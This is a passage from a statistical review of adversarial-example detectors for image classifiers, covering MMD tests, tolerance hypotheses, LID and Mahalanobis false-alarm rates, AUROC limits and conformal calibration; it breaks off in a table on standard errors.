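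They call these percentages benign false-alarm rates, which makes them easy to confuse with type I errors. Strictly speaking, they are the power of the two tests to detect the change from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1. They should also be compared with the 5.6% and 6.0% that PCD and VD rejected when there was no shift at all, so the shift itself accounts for perhaps two to four percentage points. (The comparison is rough, because those two figures come from a separate experiment, and batches that share a reference set aren't independent.)

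The low rejection rate for this shift on batches of 50 may not hold with more data. VD is the square of a difference between two averages. If that difference is roughly normal, a rejection rate of 9.75% with 100 reference images and 50 queries corresponds to a true difference of about 0.64 standard errors. With 1,000 reference images and 1,000 queries, the standard error is almost four times smaller, so the same difference is about 2.5 standard errors and VD would reject roughly 70% of the time.

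The attack produced a much larger change. PCD and VD both detected every batch of PGD images with a budget of 4/255, and the AUROC for telling attacked batches from CIFAR-10.1 batches was 0.9996 for PCD and 1.0000 for VD. One can therefore raise the threshold until few CIFAR-10.1 batches exceed it and still detect nearly all the attacks:

| CIFAR-10.1 batches flagged | Attacks detected by PCD | Attacks detected by VD |
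|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.57% | 99.93% |
| 3% | 99.90% | 100.00% |
| 5% | 99.93% | 100.00% |

This is encouraging, but it covers only one benign shift, which its creators tried to make small, and one fairly strong attack. A threshold that suits CIFAR-10.1 may be too low for photographs from a cheap camera. Weaker attacks are also harder to detect. With a budget of 1/255, VD's power on 50 PGD images was only 0.653 at the ordinary threshold, and raising the threshold would reduce it further.

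### Tests that tolerate small differences

Raising the threshold by hand works for the shifts one has tried. A more principled approach is to change the null hypothesis. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, replace "the distributions are identical" with "the distributions are no further apart than $\epsilon$":

$$H_0\colon d(P,Q) \le \epsilon, \qquad H_1\colon d(P,Q) > \epsilon.$$

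Here $\epsilon$ is a tolerance that the operator chooses, not the attacker's perturbation budget. A benign shift within the tolerance now belongs to the null hypothesis, so flagging it counts as a type I error and the test must keep it rare. (Zhijian Zhou is the first author of both this paper and the one on USAD.)

For the distance $d$ they rescale the MMD. With a Gaussian kernel, their norm-adaptive MMD is

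$$\mathrm{NAMMD}(P,Q) = \frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)}{4 - E[k(x,x')] - E[k(y,y')]}.$$

Each expectation is the average similarity within one distribution. Suppose $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is 0.1. If both average similarities are 0.2, the NAMMD is $0.1/3.6 = 0.028$, and if both are 0.8, it is $0.1/2.4 = 0.042$. The rescaling gives tightly clustered distributions a larger distance because the same MMD was easier to detect between them in the paper's simulations.

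A permutation test can't supply the threshold any more. Shuffling is justified only when reference and query images are interchangeable, but the new null hypothesis allows them to differ. The reshuffled values would show what happens when the distributions are identical, so the threshold would be too low and the test would go on flagging tolerable shifts. The researchers instead use a normal approximation for the case in which the distance is exactly $\epsilon$. With $m$ images in each set, the test rejects at the 5% level when the estimated distance exceeds

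$$\epsilon + \frac{1.645\,\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $\hat\sigma/\sqrt m$ is the estimated standard error. If $\epsilon = 0.10$, $\hat\sigma = 0.2$ and $m = 1{,}500$, the threshold is 0.1085. As the sets grow, it falls towards 0.10, not towards zero, so more data doesn't turn a tolerable difference into an alarm.

Zhou, Peng and colleagues suggest choosing $\epsilon$ by measuring the distance between two datasets that the operator already regards as close enough. For example, a company could use clean photographs from last year and this year, provided the classifier worked well on both. If no such pair exists, they suggest adding noise to clean images and using the largest amount that still seems harmless. The test then treats the measured distance as exact, so the operator needs plenty of data to estimate it.

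They checked the type I error in the hardest case, where the true distance equals the tolerance $\epsilon$. They measured the distance from ImageNet to one of its variants (a set of sketches, for example), set $\epsilon$ to that distance, and tested new samples from the same two datasets. Across four variants and sample sizes from 500 to 2,000, the test rejected 2.7% to 5.2% of the time. An ordinary two-sample test would probably reject nearly every time, since photographs and sketches are different.

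In another experiment, the researchers tied the tolerance to something an operator might care about, the change in a classifier's confidence between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs. They sorted the 1,000 ImageNet classes by the size of this change, divided them into ten groups, and set the tolerance using a group with an average change of 0.186. The test rejected about 5% of the time for groups with smaller changes and more often for groups with larger changes. The test itself used only image features, without labels or confidences.

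### What tolerance costs

The normal approximation may be least reliable when the tolerance is very small. Liu and Gandy found that the type I error of a related MMD test, with the same kind of threshold, could exceed the stated level when the margin was small. Zhou, Peng and colleagues tested their method mostly on large differences, with tolerances from 0.1 to 0.7 in their main comparison with the MMD. The slight shift to CIFAR-10.1 would probably require a much smaller tolerance, and an operator should check the false-alarm rate at that tolerance before relying on the test.

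Tolerance can also require more data. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (2021) quantifies the increase for distributions over a finite list of outcomes. If a test must tolerate distances up to $\varepsilon_1$ and detect distances above $\varepsilon_2$, the extra data it needs depends on $\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_2^2$ rather than $\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_2$. The value of $\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_2^2$ is 0.5 when tolerating 0.02 and detecting 0.2, and 1 when tolerating 0.01 and detecting 0.1, although $\varepsilon_1$ is a tenth of $\varepsilon_2$ in both cases. These are worst-case results, so they are only a rough guide for images.

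The more serious problem is that an attacker can hide within the tolerance. In one experiment, Zhou, Peng and colleagues set the tolerance to the distance between clean CIFAR-10 images and PGD images with a budget of 4/255, to see whether the test could recognise stronger attacks. An attack at 4/255 is then part of the null hypothesis, so the test is supposed to let it through. USAD detects the same attack from 10 images.

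Tolerating a small MMD helps diluted attacks most. If a fraction $\eta$ of the queries is adversarial and the rest come from the reference distribution, the MMD is $\eta$ times its value for a fully adversarial batch, and $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is $\eta^2$ times as large. If the operator tolerates an $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ of up to 1% of the full attack's value, any batch with less than 10% adversarial images is within the tolerance, and no amount of data will make the test reliably reject it.

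Larger batches can offset the power that a test of strict equality loses when clean images dilute the adversarial ones. Zhou and colleagues estimate that halving the adversarial fraction requires about four times the effective sample size, $nm/(n+m)$ for $n$ reference images and $m$ queries. With 10% adversarial images at a budget of 8/255, USAD's power rose from 0.650 to 0.961 as the batch grew from 50 to 1,000. With 5%, it reached only 0.396, partly because the reference set stayed at 100 images, which kept the effective sample size below 100.

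Neither kind of test can certify that a batch is safe. Liu and Gandy reverse the hypotheses to make this possible. Their null hypothesis is that the distributions differ by at least some margin, so rejecting it is evidence that they are close. At the 5% level, such a test would wrongly approve at most 5% of batches whose distribution lies beyond the margin. They give one version that uses a normal approximation and another that sets its threshold by bootstrapping (resampling the data). The bootstrap version controls the type I error better at small margins but has less power, so it approves fewer of the batches that are close.

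## What published results for single-input detectors say about false alarms

MMD-LID and MMD-M compare batches of images, but most published results for LID and Mahalanobis scores come from detectors that label one image at a time. The 2018 papers that introduced these detectors evaluated them mainly by AUROC, the probability that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random clean image. AUROC isn't tied to a particular threshold, so it can't give a false-alarm rate.

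### The original AUROC results

For each dataset, Ma and colleagues discarded the test images that the classifier got wrong, then used 80% of the rest to train their LID detector and 20% to evaluate it. They evaluated it on equal numbers of clean, noisy and adversarial images. Lee and colleagues trained both LID and Mahalanobis detectors on 10% of the test images and evaluated them on the other 90%.

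The table gives the AUROCs on CIFAR-10 for detectors trained and evaluated on the same attack. Ma and colleagues used a 12-layer network, and the results from Lee and colleagues are for a 34-layer ResNet. The basic iterative method repeats the fast gradient step many times, and DeepFool searches for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary.

| Attack | LID (Ma and colleagues) | LID (Lee and colleagues) | Mahalanobis (Lee and colleagues) |
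|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 0.824 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Basic iterative, stopping at the first success | 0.825 | – | – |
| Basic iterative | 0.998 | 0.963 | 0.996 |
| Saliency map | 0.959 | – | – |
| DeepFool | – | 0.885 | 0.916 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.989 | 0.822 | 0.958 |

Across three datasets, two networks and four attacks, Lee and colleagues found a higher AUROC for the Mahalanobis detector than for LID in 23 of 24 comparisons. But the two sets of LID results disagree about which attacks are hardest to detect. In one experiment, the fast gradient attack was the hardest for LID and Carlini and Wagner's attack was one of the easiest. In the other, the fast gradient attack was the easiest and Carlini and Wagner's was the hardest. The networks were different, and the attack settings may have been too, so an AUROC for LID from one experiment may not carry over to another.

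Discarding misclassified images also affects the measured false-alarm rate. Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 84.56% accurate, so discarding its errors removed about 15% of the clean test images. A deployed detector must judge these images too, because nobody knows in advance which ones the classifier will get wrong. If a detector used with this network flags 5% of correctly classified clean images and 20% of misclassified ones, its overall false-alarm rate is 7.3%.

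In the introduction to their paper, Lee and colleagues probably report an AUROC as a detection rate. They write that the Mahalanobis detector catches 95.8% of Carlini and Wagner attacks when 95% of clean images pass, but their results section and table give 95.8% as the AUROC. If clean and adversarial scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.958 corresponds to detecting only about 79% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. LID's AUROC of 0.822 corresponds to about 37%.

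### What AUROC leaves out

Suppose clean scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and adversarial scores follow one with mean 3 and the same spread. The difference between a random adversarial score and a random clean one then has mean 3 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{3}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = 0.983,$$

where $\Phi$ is the same function as in the power formula for the MMD. A threshold of 1.645 gives 5% false alarms and detects 91% of attacks.

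Now suppose that every score is higher by 1 after deployment, perhaps because the images come from a different camera. The AUROC is still 0.983, because the gap between clean and adversarial scores hasn't changed. But any clean image that would previously have scored above 0.645 now exceeds the old threshold, so the false-alarm rate rises to 26%. The detection rate also rises, to 99%, so an operator who counted only detected attacks might think the detector had improved. Raising the threshold to 2.645 would restore the original rates, but the operator couldn't tell from the AUROC that the threshold needed changing.

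The AUROC can also be high when no useful threshold exists. Suppose 98% of clean images score below every adversarial example and the other 2% score above all of them. The AUROC is 0.98. If the operator can accept false alarms on only 1% of clean images, the threshold has to sit among the highest-scoring 2%, and the detector misses every attack. Wan and Yang (2026) note in *VoteAlign* that at very low false-alarm rates, a small fraction of high-scoring clean images determines the threshold, so good overall separation may not help.

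In the house-number experiment by Lee and colleagues, the basic Mahalanobis score's detection rate of 54.5% at a 5% false-alarm rate went with an AUROC of 0.939, which sounds excellent. The normal model would predict a detection rate of about 71%. With input pre-processing, the AUROC was 0.983, and the detection rate of 92.3% was close to the model's 91%. (House numbers are not adversarial examples, but the relation between the two measures is the same.)

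### False-positive rates for LID in 2021

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) compares eight detectors on four datasets and reports the false-positive rate (the share of clean images flagged) with every detection rate. It tests LID, but describes the Mahalanobis detector without testing it.

For each attack, a separate LID detector was trained on 70% of the test images and evaluated on the other 30%. The false-positive rate therefore depends on the attack used for training, even though the clean images are the same. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results. An $L_1$ budget limits the total size of the changes to all the colour values.

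| Attack | Attacks detected | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, $L_1$ budget 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, $L_1$ budget 10 | 48.2% | 24.7% |
| PGD, $L_1$ budget 15 | 69.4% | 21.1% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 64.5% | 20.6% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 94.4% | 1.8% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 99.2% | 0.3% |

Of the 18 LID detectors for CIFAR-10, nine flagged more than 5% of clean images and eight flagged at least 15%. The average false-positive rate was 10.0% on CIFAR-10, 1.2% on MNIST, 10.8% on SVHN and 8.1% on Tiny-ImageNet. The highest rate was 34.1%, for a Tiny-ImageNet detector that detected only 54.9% of attacks. Aldahdooh and colleagues call these high false-positive rates the main limitation of LID.

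Some of the averages make the detectors look better than they are. Five of the 17 detectors for Tiny-ImageNet flagged nothing, clean or adversarial, so each counts as having a false-positive rate of zero. The other 12 have an average rate of 11.5%.

The way a logistic regression makes decisions would explain much of this pattern. It usually flags an input when the probability it computes is above one half, which treats a false alarm and a missed attack as equally bad. Nothing in that rule keeps false alarms at 5%. Suppose the clean and adversarial scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means $\Delta$ apart. If the training set has two non-adversarial images (one clean, one noisy) for every adversarial one, the cut-off lies at

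$$\frac{\Delta}{2} + \frac{\ln 2}{\Delta}$$

above the clean average. This gives:

| $\Delta$ | Attacks detected | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 42% | 11.6% |
| 0.3 | 1.5% | 0.7% |

When an attack is easy to detect, the scores barely overlap and there are few false alarms. When it's harder, the best compromise produces many false alarms and many missed attacks. When it's nearly impossible, the regression makes the fewest mistakes by calling almost everything clean. The real false-positive rates went well above this simple model's maximum of 12%, but they also rose and then fell as the attacks got stronger.

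By contrast, a detector whose threshold is set for a particular false-positive rate can come close to that rate. Feature squeezing, which compares the classifier's outputs before and after simplifying an image, had a target of 5% and flagged 5.07% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Aldahdooh and colleagues list no target for LID.

The detectors were also tested on attacks prepared against a substitute network and then used against the original one. On the 17 CIFAR-10 attacks tested both ways, LID's average detection rate fell from 66% to 30%. Its false-positive rates stayed the same because the detectors and the clean images hadn't changed. An operator can therefore measure false alarms on clean data without guessing which attack will come, but still can't tell how many attacks the detector will miss.

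### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Both methods are still common baselines. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) compares its own detector with them by "detection accuracy" on CIFAR-10, after training LID and Mahalanobis only on the fast gradient attack. It reports more than 80% accuracy for its own detector across various attacks. If accuracy means the share of all images labelled correctly, with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, a detector could reach 80% by catching every attack and flagging 40% of clean images, or by catching 60% of attacks with no false alarms. Aldahdooh and colleagues instead define a detector's accuracy as the share of successful attacks it catches, which doesn't measure false alarms on clean images.

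*A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (July 2026) uses seven measures: AUROC, area under the precision-recall curve, F1 score, specificity, accuracy, precision and recall. Specificity is the share of clean inputs that a detector passes, so the false-alarm rate is 1 minus specificity. However, the framework trains a binary classifier on its scores without setting a target false-alarm rate, and detectors with different false-alarm rates are hard to compare.

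Its experiments on text show how much the choice of measure matters. DetectGPT, a baseline that tries to recognise AI-generated text, wrongly flagged 99.9% of human-written passages in a test that compared them with text from one recent model. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was still 0.667, because it also flagged all the AI-generated passages and the two groups were the same size.

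In another experiment, the task was to tell human-written text from text with a watermark, a statistical pattern that the generating program adds on purpose. A hypothesis test designed for that watermark flagged 5.3% of the human texts and detected 48.5% of the watermarked ones. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance flagged 39.3% and detected 56.2%. The paper describes the second result as a more balanced trade-off between precision and recall. For someone checking mostly human texts, it would mean about seven times as many false alarms in exchange for a small gain in detection. (The test had the advantage of knowing the watermarking rule, and the detector used a newer way to estimate the covariance than the one Lee and colleagues used.)

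Results for the Mahalanobis detector on clean images are harder to find. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares it with a method that adds noise to radiology images. The Mahalanobis detector had a higher false-positive rate and lower accuracy on all three models. It used three layers from each of two models but only one from the third, because using more would have taken too much computation, so the three versions of the detector weren't equally strong.

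Other recent papers report results that make false alarms easier to judge. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) sets the Mahalanobis detector's false-positive rate at 5% using held-out data, then counts detections. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) lists the false-positive rate on clean images beside the detection rate for each attack.

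Wan and Yang tested detectors for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on 100,000 clean photographs kept out of training and calibration, far more than the 2018 experiments used. Their detector caught 99.97% of successful PGD attacks and raised 27 false alarms, a rate of 0.027%. Its true rate is probably between about 0.02% and 0.04%. The strongest baseline, which measures how an image's features respond to padding, caught 95.56% of the attacks and raised 89 false alarms. The CIFAR-10 evaluation by Ma and colleagues had only about 1,700 clean images, too few to measure such low rates, because at 0.027% one would expect less than one false alarm.

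Wan and Yang also point out that calibrating on images from one source guarantees the false-alarm rate only for images from that source. This is the same problem as in the AUROC example, where all the scores rose by 1 and the old threshold no longer worked.

### When attacks are rare

Experiments often use about as many adversarial images as clean ones, but a real system might see very few attacks. Suppose a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate examines 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks. It raises

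$$99{,}900 \times 0.05 = 4{,}995$$

false alarms and 95 true ones. Only about one alarm in 54 is real. In a test with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

In the 2021 comparison, LID averaged 67% detection and 10% false alarms on CIFAR-10. Those rates would give 67 true alarms and nearly 10,000 false ones. For half the alarms to be real at a 95% detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%.

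A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a detector can catch most attacks while keeping false alarms rare. In the earlier example with an AUROC of 0.983, reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% requires a threshold of 3.09, which is above the average adversarial score, so the detector catches only 46% of attacks. At the rates Wan and Yang measured, their detector would raise about 27 false alarms and 100 true ones, while their strongest baseline would raise about 89 false alarms and 96 true ones. The counts for both detectors assume PGD attacks by someone who hasn't tried to evade detection.

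How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens to the flagged images. If they go to a slower classifier, 5,000 false alarms may be tolerable. A person who spends two minutes reviewing each one would need 167 hours to get through them.

### Why the batch result gives no single-input rate

The original single-input detectors compare each image's combined score with a fixed cut-off, while two-sample tests such as MMD-LID and MMD-M set a threshold for the difference between two whole sets. The 2021 finding that MMD-LID and MMD-M rejected too many clean batches therefore doesn't mean that the original detectors flag too many clean images.

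The direction of a difference in scores also affects how often a single-input detector raises false alarms, but not how often a two-sided batch test does. In the earlier example, clean query images scored a tenth of a standard deviation higher than the reference images, which hardly affected a single-input detector but made a batch test reject about 35% of the time. If they scored lower by the same amount, the single-input detector's false-alarm rate would fall from 5% to about 4%, but a two-sided batch test would still reject about 35% of the time.

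Even when the scores shift upwards, the batch rate doesn't determine the single-input rate. When the same 50,000 images supplied both the Mahalanobis covariance and the reference scores, the batch test in the ideal model rejected about 78% of the time, but a single-input detector whose threshold flags 5% of the fitted images would flag only about 7% of fresh ones. With 5,000 fitted images, the batch test rejects practically every time and the single-input detector flags more than half of fresh images. A plotted type I error near 100% could therefore accompany either a serious or a mild problem for single images, depending on the flaw and the batch size.

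A high false alarm rate on single images does not make a batch test invalid. The LID detector that Aldahdooh and colleagues trained on PGD with an $L_1$ budget of 10 flagged 24.7% of clean images. Comparing how many images it flags in the reference set and in the query batch would turn it into a two-sample test. If both sets contain fresh clean images from the same source, and the detector scores them against a separate set of neighbours, it will flag about a quarter of each. A permutation test on the difference, run at the 5% level, would still have a type I error of at most 5%.

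## Setting and checking a detector's false-alarm rate

One of the LID detectors in the 2021 comparison flagged 24.7% of clean images. Its threshold came from a logistic regression fitted without a target false-alarm rate. An operator could keep that detector, score some clean images not used to build it, and raise the threshold until only about 5% of those images score above it. With a little care, this method gives any score, including LID and Mahalanobis, a stated false-alarm rate.

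### Conformal p-values

Statisticians call the careful version conformal inference, and they call the held-out clean images a calibration set. If there are $n$ of them and higher scores mean more unusual images, the conformal p-value of a new image is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{calibration scores} \ge \text{new score}\}}{n+1}.$$

Suppose 20 of 999 calibration images score at least as high as the new image. The new image's p-value is 21/1,000, or 0.021, so the detector flags it at a 5% level but not at a 1% level. At 5%, the detector flags an image when at most 49 calibration scores match or exceed the image's score. So it flags every image that scores above a fixed threshold, the 50th-highest calibration score.

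This works for the same reason as a permutation test. If the new image is clean and comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. Barring ties, it has a 5% chance of ranking in the top 50. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) gives the two conditions: the new image and the calibration images must be exchangeable, and the scoring function must depend only on other data. The paper's software can also calibrate a detector already in use, without retraining it.

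LID and Mahalanobis scores can violate the condition about other data in the same ways as in a two-sample test. The calibration set must not include any images used to train the classifier, fit the scores or supply the neighbours. Otherwise the calibration images may look more normal than fresh ones, which makes the threshold too low.

As in a permutation test, the 1s in the formula matter. Cai, Li and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression*, left them out of a detector for a simulated car's emergency brakes. For each camera image, the detector generates ten similar images and combines their p-values into

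$$M = \int_0^1 \prod_{i} \epsilon\, p_i^{\epsilon-1}\, d\epsilon.$$

Without the 1s in the numerator and denominator, a single generated image that scores higher than the whole calibration set has a p-value of zero, which makes $M$ infinite whatever the other nine p-values are. Adding the 1s keeps every p-value at or above $1/(n+1)$.

*ConformalGuard* (2026), which applies the method to language models that look for phishing, points out that calibration selects a threshold without changing the order of the scores. Calibration therefore doesn't make a score any better at telling attacks from clean images. With $n$ calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a detector with a level of 0.1% needs at least 999 calibration images before it can flag anything.

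### Luck in the calibration set

The 5% guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, but the operator has only one. If the 50th-highest score in that set happens to be low, the false-alarm rate will be above 5% for as long as the operator keeps that threshold.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes how the false-alarm rate varies between random calibration sets. When scores have no ties, the rate follows a beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, where $\ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$, $n$ is the number of calibration images and $\alpha$ is the chosen level. With 99 calibration images and a level of 5%, the rate has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points and about a 13% chance of exceeding 7.5%. The standard deviation divided by the level is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$,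 so a level of 0.1% requires fifty times as many calibration images as a level of 5% for the same relative precision.

A stronger guarantee covers the calibration set in hand. The operator picks a small probability $\delta$ and sets the threshold so that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the false-alarm rate of the resulting detector is at most $\alpha$. Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, find this threshold by lowering the cut-off for the p-value until the beta distribution puts no more than $\delta$ of its probability above $\alpha$. For a level of 5% and $\delta$ = 10%, this gives:

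| Calibration images | Standard deviation of the false-alarm rate with a cut-off of 0.05 | Cut-off for the stronger guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2.2 points | 0.020 |
| 999 | 0.7 points | 0.041 |
| 9,999 | 0.2 points | 0.047 |

With 99 images, the stronger guarantee lowers the average false-alarm rate to 2%, so the detector misses some attacks that it would have caught at 5%. Both effects are small with 9,999 images.

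Wan and Yang calibrated their detectors this way, with 50,000 clean images, a level of 0.1% and $\delta$ = 5%. The ordinary rule would set the threshold at the 50th-highest calibration score, but their threshold is the 39th-highest.

An operator who wants to choose the level later can use a version by Bates and colleagues that holds for every level at once. With 1,000 calibration images and $\delta$ = 10%, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

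### When the clean data changes

Both guarantees assume that new clean images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, so a benign shift can break either. Wan and Yang measured this for GeoLID, a LID-based detector. They set its threshold on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, aiming for at most 0.5% false alarms, then tested it on clean images from three other datasets. It flagged 0.9% of texture photographs, 2.0% of food photographs and 56.95% of satellite images.

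The threshold was already accurate for ImageNet, so more ImageNet photographs wouldn't have helped. Recalibrating on 3,000 satellite images lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.20%. It also reduced the share of attacks detected from 84% to 29%, so much of the earlier detection rate had come from a threshold that flagged most satellite images anyway. These detection rates are based on only about 100 successful attacks. Other scores raised far fewer false alarms on satellite images with their ImageNet thresholds. For example, a baseline that measures how features respond to padding flagged 0.05% of the clean images.

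If the mix of images has changed but nothing else has, the operator can weight the calibration images instead of collecting new ones. Suppose the calibration set has 900 daytime photographs and 100 taken at night, but half of the new photographs are taken at night. Counting each night photograph as 5 and each daytime one as 5/9 gives the two groups equal total weight. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) explains that correct weights restore the guarantee but can reduce power. In this example, a night photograph that scores higher than every calibration image gets a p-value of 5/1,005, or about 0.005, compared with about 0.001 without weights.

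The weights usually have to be estimated, and an operator who estimates them from unscreened traffic may treat an attacker's images as part of the new mix. Weighting also can't help if the calibration set contains nothing like the new images, as when the calibration set is from ImageNet and the new images are satellite photographs.

Attacks hidden in the calibration set usually make a detector flag too few images. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that outliers in calibration data usually have this effect because their high scores raise the threshold. If 100 of 999 calibration images are attacks that outscore every clean image, a threshold set at the 50th-highest score falls in the middle of the attacks' scores. The detector then raises almost no false alarms but misses about half of all similar attacks.

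Attacks that score lower than clean images have the opposite effect, and Carlini and Wagner produced such attacks against one detector. But the false-alarm rate rises only slightly. If 100 of the 999 images are low-scoring attacks, the threshold depends on the other 899, and the average false-alarm rate goes from 5% to 50/900, or 5.6%.

### Combining several layers

LID and Mahalanobis detectors compute a score at each of several layers, and each layer can have its own valid p-value. The trouble starts when a detector flags an image if any layer rejects. With five independent tests at the 5% level, the false-alarm rate is

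$$1 - 0.95^5 = 22.6\%.$$

Layers of the same network aren't independent, so the combined false-alarm rate is usually somewhat lower than it would be if they were. If all five p-values were always identical, testing each layer at 5% would give a combined rate of 5%. The Bonferroni correction tests each layer at 1%, which keeps the combined rate at or below 5% however the layers depend on one another.

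Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the p-values, so it can flag an image that is slightly unusual at every layer. Its standard threshold assumes the p-values are independent. If five layers always gave the same p-value, a test at the 5% level would flag an image whenever that value was 0.16 or less, which would happen for 16% of clean images.

Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, use Fisher's method in a way that doesn't need the assumption to hold. Their detector goes through these steps:

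1. At each layer, find the image's nearest neighbours among labelled clean images and count how many belong to each class.
2. Compute a p-value for how unusual those counts are among clean images that the network assigns to the same class.
3. For every other class, compute a p-value for how unusual the counts are among clean images that really belong to it.
4. Combine the p-values across layers, separately for each class.
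5. Take the largest combined value among the other classes, divide it by the value for the predicted class, and take the logarithm.

Suppose an attacker makes the network classify a dog as a truck. If the image's combined value is 0.01 as a truck and 0.4 as a dog, its score is $\log 40$, or 3.7. If a real truck's combined value is 0.5 as a truck and its highest value for any other class is 0.02, its score is $\log 0.04$, or $-3.2$.

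The detector then compares this score with a threshold set on clean images. Because this step calibrates the final score, the values combined into it don't have to be valid p-values. Raghuram and colleagues describe using the same clean images to estimate the p-values and to set the threshold, which could push the false-alarm rate on new images above its target. Their experiments don't show by how much, since they report measures that need no threshold. They avoid the full AUROC, which they consider too optimistic when attacks are rare. LID did poorly in nearly all of their tests on adversarial examples, while the Mahalanobis detector did well in some and badly in others.

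Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, adjust the cut-offs for the individual layers instead. They sort the $K$ p-values and flag the image if, for any $i$, the $i$-th smallest is at most

$$\frac{\alpha\, i}{K(1+\varepsilon)\sum_{j=1}^{K} 1/j}.$$

The sum allows for any dependence among the layers, and $\varepsilon$ allows for an unlucky draw of the calibration set. With five layers, a level of 5% and $\varepsilon = 1$, the test flags an input if the smallest p-value is at most 0.0022, or the second smallest is at most 0.0044, and so on up to 0.011 for the largest.

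They tested the method on images from other datasets, not on adversarial examples. For a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, at a false-alarm rate of 10%, using Mahalanobis scores from five layers instead of the penultimate layer alone raised detection from 85.5% to 96.9% for ImageNet photographs and from 82.8% to 87.9% for images of house numbers. They calibrated on images from the classifier's own training set, which strictly speaking breaks the guarantee for new images, but the measured false-alarm rates stayed within the bound.

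Adding more scores to a detector doesn't always improve it. Reehorst and Schniter trained detectors on nine CIFAR-10 classes and tried to detect the tenth. When they added more kinds of score, including a Mahalanobis score, the average detection rate fell from 80.3% to 75.2% at a false-alarm rate of 25%.

### Combining many images

An operator who wants one verdict per batch might apply Fisher's method to the p-values of all its images. Bates and colleagues prove that this fails, even when the images are independent. Every p-value uses the same calibration set, so if the calibration scores happen to be low, all the p-values are too small together. For a batch $\gamma$ times as large as the calibration set, the type I error at the 5% level approaches

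$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645}{\sqrt{1+\gamma}}\right)$$

as both sets grow. This is 20.5% when the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, and still 9% when it is half as large. The correlation between any two p-values is tiny, about 0.001 with 1,000 calibration images, but it adds up over a large batch.

One solution is to calibrate on whole batches. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) does this for models that make predictions from tables of data. It computes a statistic on each clean batch, then checks whether the new batch's value is extreme compared with the clean batches' values. At the 5% level, this takes at least 19 clean batches.

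The same idea would work for MMD-LID and MMD-M, even if the reference set had supplied the covariance or the neighbours. The test would compare each clean batch and the new batch with the same reference set in the same way, so a flaw in the comparison would affect every batch equally. However, the method needs a lot of clean data, since 19 batches of 500 images require 9,500 images on top of the reference set.

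Some operators care more about what share of their alarms are false than about the false-alarm rate. They can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values of $m$ images, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $\alpha k/m$, and flags the $k$ images with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that, with conformal p-values, this procedure keeps the expected share of false alarms among all alarms at or below $\alpha$, even though the p-values share a calibration set.

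This procedure can need a lot of calibration data. Hennhöfer and Preisach give an example with 1,000 calibration images, 1,000 new images and a target of 10%. If ten of the new images are anomalies that outscore everything else, the procedure finds all ten. If there are only five, it finds 3.1% of them on average, because the smallest possible p-value is too large for a group of five. By the same arithmetic, finding 100 such attacks among 100,000 images takes about 10,000 calibration images.

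The target is also an average, so the share of false alarms in a particular batch can exceed it. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper bounds on the actual share that hold for many cut-offs at once.

### Evaluating a detector as a hypothesis test

A stated level still needs checking, because a mistake in the code or the data can invalidate any of these guarantees. The checks go in this order:

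1. Divide the clean images into separate sets for training the classifier, fitting the features, calibrating the threshold and testing.
2. Fix the detector and its threshold, then measure the type I error on the test images. If it is clearly above the stated level, find the cause before going on.
3. Measure the power against each attack at that same threshold.
4. Report the uncertainty of both figures.
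5. Measure the alarm rate on shifted clean data and report it separately from the type I error.

If the true rate is $\alpha$ and the experiment makes $N$ independent decisions on clean data, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{N}}.$$

For a true rate of 5%:

| Clean batches | Standard error | Range for about 95% of experiments |
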